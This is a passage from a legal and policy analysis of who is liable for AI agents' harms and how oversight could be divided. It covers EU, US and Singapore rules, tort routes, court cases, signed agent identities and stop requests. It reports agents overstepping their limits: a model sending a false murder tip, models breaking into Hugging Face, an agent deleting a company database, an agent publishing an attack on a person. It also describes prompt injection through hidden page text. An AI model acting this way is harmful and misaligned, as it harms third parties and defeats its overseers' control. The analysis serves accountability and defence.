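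On 9 October 2026, after the fake murder tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The statement is not a law, so a company that reports late breaks no rule unless a statute, regulation or contract requires the report. The administration prefers to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules, while members of Congress have proposed bills on developers' liability.

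Any federal technical standards for AI agents would also be voluntary unless a law, a government purchaser or a private contract required them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but doesn't police companies, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has also sought comments on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do.

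### The duties compared

| Jurisdiction and rule | Party bound | Monitor | Cap | Halt | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Agent developer | Design the system so that people can monitor it | Built-in limits where appropriate | Provide a stop control | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer, but not consumers | Assign overseers, monitor, keep logs | Follow any limits in the instructions | Suspend use if a serious risk appears | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
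| EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider | Assess risks and report serious incidents | Reduce systemic risks | No specific duty to stop a customer's agent | Yes, since August 2026 |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Platform | Yearly risk assessment, for very large platforms | Reduce systemic risks, for very large platforms | Act on reports of illegal content; suspend repeat offenders | Yes |
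| Singapore: agentic AI framework | Mainly deployers | Test and monitor agents | Limit tools and access | Prepare to take agents offline | No |
| US: FTC | Businesses | No set duty | No set duty | Stop a practice if ordered | Yes, case by case |
| US: Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | Report incidents | Nothing specific | Repair harm | Not by itself |
| US: NIST standards | Nobody | Voluntary standards in development | Voluntary work on authorisation | Nothing binding | No |

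## Who can be made to pay for an agent's harm today?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law treats it as property. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*. Someone harmed by an agent has to sue a company or a user behind it. Existing law works fairly well when an agent injures someone or damages property, but it often fails people who have only lost money, a common risk with agents that shop and pay.

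| Route | Whom it reaches | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A broken promise that caused a loss | Caps on damages; strangers have no contract |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Usually no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss |
| Product liability | Manufacturers and sellers | A defect that caused the harm | Software may not count as a product; financial loss alone is not enough |
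| Vicarious liability | An employer or similar principal | A wrong by someone acting for them | Software can't commit a wrong |

### Contract

The printer buyer's clearest claim is against the seller, who took $1,000 and shipped nothing, but that seller has probably disappeared. The buyer also has a contract with the agent's developer, but to win a claim under it, they would have to show that the developer broke a promise. The main providers promise little in their terms about what an agent will do, and some cap damages at $100 or a few months' fees.

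It is also unclear when an agent's order binds the user. Reed and colleagues cite a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission. Under this law, which has force only in countries that adopt it, the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A seller who hid instructions in a web page to make an agent order four printers would know the order was unintended, so the user wouldn't be bound. An honest seller who received the same order would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user would be bound.

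If an agent overloads a shopkeeper's website, the developer's terms can't limit the shopkeeper's claim, because the shopkeeper never agreed to them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between businesses and their suppliers do not bind consumers or regulators. A clause that makes the user responsible only lets the provider try to recover from the user whatever the shopkeeper wins from it. The shopkeeper normally can't enforce the user's promise to supervise the agent, because the user made that promise to the provider.

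### Negligence

Negligence is the main claim available to a third party harmed by an agent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused a foreseeable harm. They can bring the claim against a user, a deployer, a developer or a model provider. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing a supplier, testing the agent, monitoring it and responding to incidents. It also expects the standard of care to rise as good practice becomes clearer.

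Carelessness can be hard to prove when an industry is new. A 2024 essay in the magazine Noema argued that AI developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Some precautions for agents are now common enough to count as well established. For example, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a payment, so a competitor whose agent spends $1,000 without asking would have to explain why it skipped that step.

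*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) identifies foreseeability as another common obstacle to liability. A developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's exact steps. That argument is weak for prompt injection, because providers warn about it in their own documents. It was stronger for the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, but the publicity about that case makes it harder for the next developer to make the same argument.

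Under negligence law, a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if its agent caused harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. If the best available check blocks 89 of every 100 dangerous commands, someone harmed by one of the other 11 may be unable to show that anybody was careless.

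The biggest gap concerns *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. US law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender who relied on it lost money. The lender couldn't recover for the accountants' negligence because it had no special relationship with them.

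Ramakrishnan compares this to a stock trader whose escaped parrot chatters about the markets. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice can't sue the trader, even if the loss was foreseeable. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly releases an agent prone to fraud may owe nothing to the strangers the agent defrauds. The printer buyer is in a slightly better position because they have a relationship with the developer, but their claim is then subject to the contract and its liability cap.

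### Product liability

US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect, in a product's design, manufacture or warnings (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025). An agent that can empty a bank account without asking might have a defective design. The claimant would typically have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one with a spending limit outside the model.

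A product liability claim can succeed only if the court accepts that the agent is a product. Mukherjee and Chang note that the standard US summary of product liability law refers to "tangible personal property", which software isn't. But courts are becoming more flexible. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app.

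Product liability also tends to judge a product by what its buyers expect, which can leave out other people it harms. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a US appeals court that rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by victims of a bomb made from its product, because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, an agent that sends thousands of requests to a small shop's website might work just as its user expected, so a claim by the shop could fail for the same reason.

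Product liability mostly doesn't cover companies' internal tests, because the company hasn't sold anything. That would exclude the test in which an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the police. Product liability also generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the printer buyer gains nothing by calling the agent defective.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, under the principal's control. An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner. Software can't agree to anything in the legal sense. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, adds that software can't hold property or lose a licence, so the usual penalties for a disloyal agent have no effect on it.

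According to the paper, it is also hard to say who the principal would be. The user gives the task, but the model's trainer, its host and the agent's developer all shape what the software does. An AI agent cannot give the user the undivided loyalty that a human agent owes a principal, because it has to follow the developer's safety rules even when the user objects.

Courts may still borrow from agency law, especially its rules on authority. Frankfurt Kurnit describe three that could apply:

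- *Actual authority* is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. In the printer case, this is to buy one printer for at most $300.
- *Apparent authority* is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, based on the principal's conduct. The user gave the agent a login and a stored card, so an honest seller could argue that it reasonably relied on the order for four.
- *Ratification* means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards. A user who knows about the mistake and keeps all four printers has probably ratified the order.

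A court that applies only agency law's rules on authority to AI agents could treat users unfairly. Those rules protect outsiders by binding the principal to deals the agent appeared to have authority to make, but agency law also lets the principal claim compensation from an agent who disobeyed. A human assistant who ordered four printers by mistake would owe the user compensation. Software can't pay, so the user would be liable to the seller and have nobody to recover the loss from.

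A court could avoid this by treating the company that runs the software as the user's legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible way to apply agency law, but companies can use their terms to narrow the duties they would owe. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would not apply agency law directly. They use it to identify problems, such as agents exceeding their authority, that engineers should solve in software.

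Vicarious liability has a similar problem, because AI can't commit a legal wrong. In *Tort Law and AI*, Lim and Morgan (2024) therefore expect a gap in liability to open as software replaces employees. If a shop assistant negligently injures a customer, the customer can sue the shop without proving that the shop itself was careless. If software does the assistant's job, the customer may have to prove the shop's carelessness.

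Even if courts treated agents like employees, the employer would pay only for wrongs within the scope of the job. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in a separate conversation. The user and developer might escape vicarious liability because the fraud was unrelated to the party. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes applying ordinary product law when the agent is a simple tool, and rules on professionals and independent contractors when the user and agent plan together. For an agent that drifts from its task, the paper combines the employment rules with strict product liability.

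### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

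Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline had carelessly given a customer false information, even though the correct policy was on another page of the same website.

Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because he was a customer who had relied on what the airline told him. Many people harmed by someone else's agent have no such relationship with the company behind it. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

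In June 2026, a German court reached a similar result, holding Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejecting its defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). That reasoning could weaken terms that require users to verify everything an agent does, although the case concerned published information, not purchases.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable to people who never dealt with it directly. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says the software discriminated against him and other applicants. In 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring to it.

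The alleged agent is Workday, a company that can pay damages, so the court did not have to treat software as a person. If the theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could sue the supplier as well as the employer. But the theory depends on US discrimination laws, which count an employer's agents as employers, so it wouldn't automatically extend to a shopping agent.

The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, it let claims under California law continue, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim and refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge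 to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date.

Workday's arguments show how hard it can be to prove that software caused a harm. The company says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. An applicant can't easily answer these arguments without records that Workday and the employers hold.

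The main 2026 ruling on an autonomous agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned access to a website and did not settle other kinds of liability. In August, Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) still described responsibility for an AI system acting on its own as legally untested. Two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but its chief executive said the company would not take legal action at that time.

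### California bars the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence similar to Air Canada's. The law therefore covers model providers, agent developers, deployers and users.

Under AB 316, none of them is automatically liable, because the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it or that somebody else was at fault. In the printer case, the developer could blame the fraudulent seller or a user who ignored a confirmation screen, but the law would stop it from blaming the agent's independent choice, a bad excuse that the Canadian tribunal rejected without needing a statute.

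### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, although a substantial modification can bring an existing agent under the new rules.

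A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider cybersecurity, the product's ability to keep learning and how it interacts with other products. A company can also be liable if it fails to supply a necessary security update.

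**Manufacturers.** A company counts as an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or sells it under its own name. Anyone who substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer too. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a person injured by a start-up's agent might be able to sue both the start-up and the provider of its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

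An online marketplace can be liable in some cases, but only for products sold through it. A website doesn't become responsible for an agent just because the agent visits it. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That could exempt some agents that volunteers build, but a company that puts the same software into a commercial product would still be covered.

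**Proof.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

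**Losses.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the claimant used the property only for professional purposes. It covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the claimant made no professional use of the data. An individual whose agent deletes their family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. PocketOS couldn't claim for its database, because only natural persons can claim and the data was for business use.

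The directive does not cover the printer order because the order injured nobody and damaged no property or data. The buyer lost only $1,000, and the directive's introduction lists pure economic loss among the harms that do not create liability by themselves. The list also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws. This limitation is serious because the directive bans contract terms that exclude its protections, which would have helped the buyer, given the caps in providers' terms.

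### When nobody has a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. The main US hacking law, for example, requires intent. A user who asks for market research may not intend or expect an agent to break into a competitor's computer to get it. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody would be liable under today's law.

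*Crimes without criminals* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2025) uses the term "hard AI crime" for harm that no human planned or could foresee. Prosecuting the company doesn't solve the problem, because US and English law both still require a human with a guilty mind. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that US law can hold a company responsible for a crime by any employee, while under English law the offender must be a senior manager.

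The same gap can leave victims without compensation. Ramakrishnan describes a case in which a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds an innocent person to do it. The victim probably can't sue for deceit, because neither the user nor the developer intended to deceive anyone. A negligence claim doesn't help either, because the loss is purely financial. A human employee who committed the same fraud would be liable, and the employer might be too.

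Other scholars think the law can work without finding intent in a machine. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that rules based on intent might give AI users immunity. They propose judging the people and organisations behind the agent by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay go further, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so they could treat an AI system's intent the same way.

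Many of these people can still be held liable for recklessness or negligence. Someone who leaves an agent running without restrictions, knowing that it has attacked a stranger, is taking an obvious risk. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh kept it running for six more days. If it had defamed somebody else in that time, the operator could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the danger.

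But a court can't convict someone of an intentional crime for being careless, or find them careless if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil's warning therefore applies most strongly to careful operators and to crimes that require intent. For fraud against strangers, even a careless developer may escape liability. Ayres and Balkin's approach would close that gap only if courts also extended the duty of care to this kind of financial loss.

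### When the user is unknown or has no money

A good legal claim is worth little if the claimant can't find the defendant. US courts let people sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask a platform or internet company to identify the defendant. Shambaugh could have tried this with GitHub, but a platform may have only a disposable email address and the IP address of a rented server. The search might take months and cost more than the claim is worth.

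The victim could sue the platform instead, but Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. The victim could also sue the model provider, if they can identify it, but they would have to show that the provider was careless or its model defective, and that this caused the harm. This is much harder when an operator switches between several providers.

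If the user can't pay in full, how much the victim can recover depends on whether another party is also at fault. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of property damage, and a court finds the user 80% responsible and the developer 20%. The user has only $2,000. In US states where each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $10,000 from the developer and $2,000 from the user. In states where the defendants are *jointly and severally liable*, the victim can recover the full amount from either, so the developer has to pay the $48,000 that the user can't. Companies liable for the same damage under the new EU directive are also jointly and severally liable.

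Neither rule helps if no company is liable. If the user runs a downloaded model with free software on their own machine, and nobody else was careless, the victim can recover only the user's $2,000.

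## How could the oversight duties be divided and connected?

Before an agent starts work, companies can agree on who will watch, limit and stop it. The schemes published so far divide these tasks fairly well among companies that have contracts with one another, but they leave out the websites the agent visits. A marketplace that notices fraud, for example, also needs technical links to someone who can stop the agents involved. By late 2026 companies had built some of these links, but a website still had no standard way to ask another company to halt an agent.

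### The cloud model and its limits

Cloud companies, which rent out computers and software, divide security with their customers through a *shared-responsibility model*. The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures what it puts there. The boundary depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare server looks after the operating system, while a customer who rents a finished email service mainly decides who may log in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early customers often assumed that Amazon would protect anything they stored with it, so spelling out the division helped.

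This works because a server doesn't decide what to do with the data on it. An agent chooses its own steps, and the result can be wrong even if every step was permitted. SiliconANGLE gives the example of an agent that sends customer records to the wrong person, even though it has a valid identity, approved access to the records and permission to send email. No layer failed, since the login system recognised the right agent, the database answered a permitted request and the email service delivered the message.

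SiliconANGLE proposes dividing the work by the stages of a decision instead: what the business wanted, what authority it gave the agent, what the agent did, what happened as a result and how to recover. Every stage, and every handoff between companies, would have a named owner before the agent went live. The vendor would supply safe defaults and reliable records, and the customer would decide how much authority to delegate. The two would also agree on who can stop the agent outside working hours. A large company can negotiate these terms with its suppliers, but an individual consumer, such as someone using an agent to buy a printer, can't.

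### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a more detailed scheme, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. "Platform" here means the infrastructure that runs the AI, not a website that an agent visits. The framework names eight roles and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component.

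| CoSAI role | Main oversight work |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Test the model and disclose its weaknesses |
| Model-serving company | Secure access to the running model; check inputs and outputs |
| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure; report incidents on it |
| Agent framework provider | Isolate the agent's tools and control their use |
| Application developer | Build guardrails, access limits and a way to override the agent |
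| Data provider | Check the data's quality, origin and privacy |
| Governance staff | Set rules and acceptable risks; plan for incidents |
| User | Follow the rules and report anything odd |

CoSAI moves accountability away from users as agents become more independent. The user or their organisation is accountable for an agent that acts only when a person starts each step, and the application developer is accountable for one that carries out approved plans or works under supervision. For the most independent agents, the developer shares accountability with the framework provider, which breaks the rule of one accountable party where confusion is most likely. The general direction is still sensible. OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's terms instead make users responsible however independently the agent works.

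The framework is most specific about halting. CoSAI's example has five levels of intervention, from gentle guidance to emergency shutdown, and names who may order each. An immediate halt after a safety violation should take about ten seconds. Organisations that run the most independent agents should test their kill switches every month or after each deployment. These are good practices, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even a fast halt can't replace a limit on what the agent may delete.

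None of the eight roles in CoSAI's framework fits a marketplace that never agreed to host the agent. In one example, CoSAI divides accountability for a prompt injection attack on a customer service chatbot among the model provider, the cloud company, the application developer and the organisation using the chatbot. In the printer case, the marketplace can remove the hidden text from its page, but the framework gives it no task and no right to an answer from the agent's developer. CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to laws and contracts, and the marketplace may have no contract with the developer.

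Adding a ninth role for the websites that agents visit would help. The websites would report serious problems and provide evidence, and the developer would publish a contact for these reports and reply within a set time.

Any such scheme also has to settle who has final authority. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) would let model providers limit what their models can do in general, but leave decisions about particular actions to the organisation that authorises those actions and bears the consequences. This makes sense when an agent acts inside a company, but when it acts on someone else's website, the website's owner also bears some of the consequences and should be able to refuse an action that the deployer has approved.

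### Signed requests

Websites need each agent to have a name that other software can't easily copy. *Web Bot Auth*, a proposed internet standard, adds a cryptographic signature to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how this works. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can then count, slow or block requests linked to the address.

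The signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, acknowledge that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares checking the signature to learning who is at the door without learning whether to let them in. An operator can also abandon a blocked address and set up another.

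In September 2026, the design was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Agents that work in the customer's own browser, such as Comet's assistant, can still look like the customer.

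A signature also usually identifies the service, not the person using it. If one customer of a shopping agent commits fraud, a website may have to choose between tolerating the fraud and blocking all the agent's customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites lose sight of individual users in this way. One remedy is a *hashed user ID*, a code that stands for one account without revealing the person's name. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that websites can now use such codes to act against a single account behind a shared agent.

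These codes can reduce privacy. If a developer sent the same code to every website, the sites could combine their records and follow one person across the web. A different code for each site would prevent this, but then two shops couldn't tell that the same account had defrauded both.

A website owner who wants to complain also needs to know whom to contact. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, would let operators publish their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys in a form that software can read. Its June version takes its fields from an existing registry for software clients, which already has a field for contact details.

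### Permissions that a website can cancel

A website also needs to know what the user has allowed the agent to do. OAuth, the technology behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, lets a user give an application a token for certain actions on one service. The service can cancel the token without locking the user out. But an agent working in a signed-in browser doesn't need a token, because it can use the user's whole session.

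In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends that for every important request from an agent, services check who sent it, whether the user's permission covers that exact action, and whether the permission has expired or the user has cancelled it. After the action, the service should give the user a receipt, so that they can see what the agent did and challenge it.

An OAuth token covers only one service. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that it can't connect an agent's activity on different websites, or a helper agent to the agent that created it. They propose an ID for each *agent instance*, one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and history. An investigator could then link a scam on three websites to one instance and leave the developer's other customers alone.

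Chan and colleagues also propose *agent channels*, which are separate entrances to a website for agents. During an incident, the website could close the agent entrance and keep the human one open. Developers might have their agents use this entrance if it were faster or more reliable than ordinary pages, but they have less reason to do so as agents get better at using pages designed for people. Separate entrances also make the web less open if websites admit only agents from developers they like.

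### Matching records without sharing them

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect a marketplace's record of an order with the provider's record of the model call behind it, without either company handing over its full records. An authorised investigator, such as the marketplace's abuse team, puts a unique reference code in text that the agent will read. The investigator notes when the agent reads it, then asks providers to search for the code in log entries from within a few minutes of that time. A match identifies the session and account, and the provider can act against the account.

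In tests with agents that didn't filter their input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in a conversation. Some web agents summarise a page before the model sees it, which can remove the code, so the researchers also tested marks based on a page's subject, layout and style. At one setting, this method detected 96.9% of marked web pages but also wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active, about 1,060 would match, so a provider should not suspend anyone on that evidence alone.

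This method is still a research proposal. A shared log of everything agents do would make matching easier, but it would expose far more about users.

### 500 odd orders in ten minutes

Suppose 500 accounts on a marketplace each order four $250 printers within ten minutes, all from a seller who joined last week, for a total of $500,000. The marketplace can immediately hold the orders, hide the listing and stop paying the seller, without knowing whether agents are involved. This protects its own customers, but if the seller is defrauding agents, the same agents may be buying from that seller on other websites. The orders might also be genuine, for example if a popular video recommended the printer.

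Suppose also that 300 orders carry one developer's signature, 120 carry another's and 80 come from ordinary browsers without a signature.

| Whom the marketplace can notify | How it reaches them | What they can check | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers | Contact details published with their keys | Whether users asked for four printers | Affected sessions; all their agents' purchases of the listing |
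| The 500 account holders | Messages to their accounts | Whether they want the order | Their own order and agent |
| Model providers | Through the developers, or with a log search | Whether the listing appears in other sessions | Model access for the affected accounts |
| Payment companies | Existing fraud contacts | Other payments to the seller | Pending charges and payouts |

The marketplace should ask for something narrow, such as a 30-minute pause on purchases of this listing, because stopping the agents altogether could interrupt someone's half-finished flight booking. The request should include the order times, the hashed user IDs, a copy of the listing and a reason. The first developer might compare the 300 baskets with its users' instructions and find that in 290 cases the user had asked for only one printer. It could then block the listing for all its users and tell the marketplace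 that the other ten orders were intentional.

The marketplace has no developer to contact about the 80 unsigned orders. It can ask the account holders whether they used an agent, and which one. It could also put a reference code in the listing and ask the main model providers to search for that code. The listing would stay visible to agents, but purchases would be blocked.

For the developers to respond within minutes, several things must already exist:

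- a published address for urgent requests, which someone or some software monitors at night;
- a way to check that a request really comes from the marketplace, such as a signature;
- a common format that the developer's software can read;
- a record that links each hashed user ID to a running session;
- a tested control that can pause one session or one listing, and staff who may use it without waiting for a lawyer.

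Without these, the marketplace would have to write to a general support address. The developer would ask for proof, and lawyers on both sides would consider what customer data they could share. That could easily take days.

In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, taking more than 17,000 autonomous actions, according to SiliconANGLE. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test. Chocron and colleagues explain that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The companies connected the attack to the test only when their two investigations converged.

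Creating the missing channel would require technical standards. Meunier and Major deliberately leave out any method for one website to warn another about an agent. Companies would also have to agree to respond. In 2025, Chan and colleagues reviewed public systems for reporting AI incidents and found that nothing committed companies or governments to act on the reports.

### Exclusion, surveillance and abuse

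Websites can exclude agents more easily once the agents identify themselves, as Amazon's treatment of shopping agents suggests. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan suggests that platforms could block agents that don't follow identification rules, to reduce spam and impersonation. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), more cautiously recommends limited experiments in which a payment service might slow down agents without an ID but would still let them in.

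Identification requirements for agents should also depend on the stakes. AI Frontiers compares agents to people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent shouldn't need an ID to read a public page, but a marketplace could reasonably require one for a $1,000 purchase.

Web Bot Auth avoids one kind of gatekeeper because any operator can publish a key without joining a central register. But websites may let another company check signatures for them. If most websites chose Cloudflare, its default settings could determine which agents can use much of the web.

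Monitoring also threatens users' privacy. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the records investigators need to trace an agent's mistake can themselves become a form of surveillance. A medical agent's log, for example, may contain intimate details about patients. The researchers suggest giving each investigator access only to the relevant part of a record, and keeping routine data for a shorter time than evidence of an incident. In the printer case, the developer can report, without sharing any conversations, that 290 users wanted one printer.

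Some people, such as whistleblowers, also need to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold an agent user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action. This would hide users' identities from ordinary websites, but a leak from the intermediary could expose many users at once.

People could abuse stop requests too. A seller might report a competitor's listing as fraudulent, and a marketplace with its own shopping agent might try to halt its rivals' agents. Attackers could send thousands of false reports to hide a real one. Chocron and colleagues would therefore accept requests only from authorised parties, log and limit those requests, and have the provider review each one before acting.

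A full review could take too long to stop a fraud in progress. Developers could instead apply a short, narrow pause automatically and require a person to review anything longer. If the marketplace is wrong about the printers, a 30-minute pause does buyers little harm.

Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider keeps the request secret from the agent's operator. This makes sense in a criminal investigation, but it is harder to accept in everyday cases because an innocent user can't appeal against a request they never hear about. Normally, the user should learn who asked for the pause, why, and how to appeal. The pause should also end automatically unless someone renews it for a stated reason. If developers published how many requests they received from each website and how many they rejected, it would be easier to spot a marketplace that used requests against competitors.

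### Agents that no provider can stop

None of these links works reliably for an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machine and doesn't want websites to recognise it. A log search only works if a provider runs the model, and Meunier and Major designed their signatures for honest operators who want their agents recognised. Strict identification rules could push dishonest operators towards unsigned, self-hosted agents, though those operators would lose the convenience and power of the best commercial models.

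Websites can still limit the actions that agents take. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual and a way to undo mistakes, because these work even when a website has no evidence of who sent the software. In the 500-account example, the marketplace's hold stops the 80 unsigned orders as well as the 420 signed ones, whichever model produced them.

These controls are also the easiest to introduce. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent ID is useful only if other companies recognise it, while a way to reverse an agent's actions helps even if few companies adopt it. A marketplace can start holding suspicious orders from new sellers without waiting for developers to agree on a standard.

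## Which liability rules would make each party take care?

If one party must pay for all harm, the others have little reason to take even cheap precautions, and no single party can prevent every kind of harm. A negligence rule is better in theory, because each party pays if it skips a precaution worth taking. But it works only if victims sue, courts correctly judge which precautions were worth taking, and defendants can pay. Recent proposals in the US Congress mostly target developers and do little to make platforms more careful.

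### The economics of taking care

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Spending $50 to avoid a $20 loss makes society poorer. Economists therefore look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked who is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result. A provider that can test a filter on millions of sessions is much better placed to do this than a user who may meet one fraudulent seller in ten years.

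In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A delivery company can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by making fewer trips. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to cancel a trip that is barely worth making. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so it considers the risk when deciding whether to make each trip.

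Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) explains why parties do too little when they divide the whole gain or loss among themselves and nobody can see who contributed what. Each one gets only part of the benefit of its own effort. For example, a company that pays half of a loss saves only 50 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents.

### A worked example

Suppose each user of a shopping agent has a 2% chance every year of losing $1,000 to a bad purchase, an expected loss of $20. There are three ways to reduce it:

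- The provider, which also runs the agent in this example, can filter out misleading pages. This costs $2 per user per year and cuts the chance by 0.8 percentage points.
- The platform can check unusual orders, which costs $4 and cuts the chance by 0.6 points.
- The user can carefully review every purchase, which takes $25 worth of time and cuts the chance by 0.5 points.

These figures are invented, but a filter that serves everyone probably does cost less per user than hours of reading.

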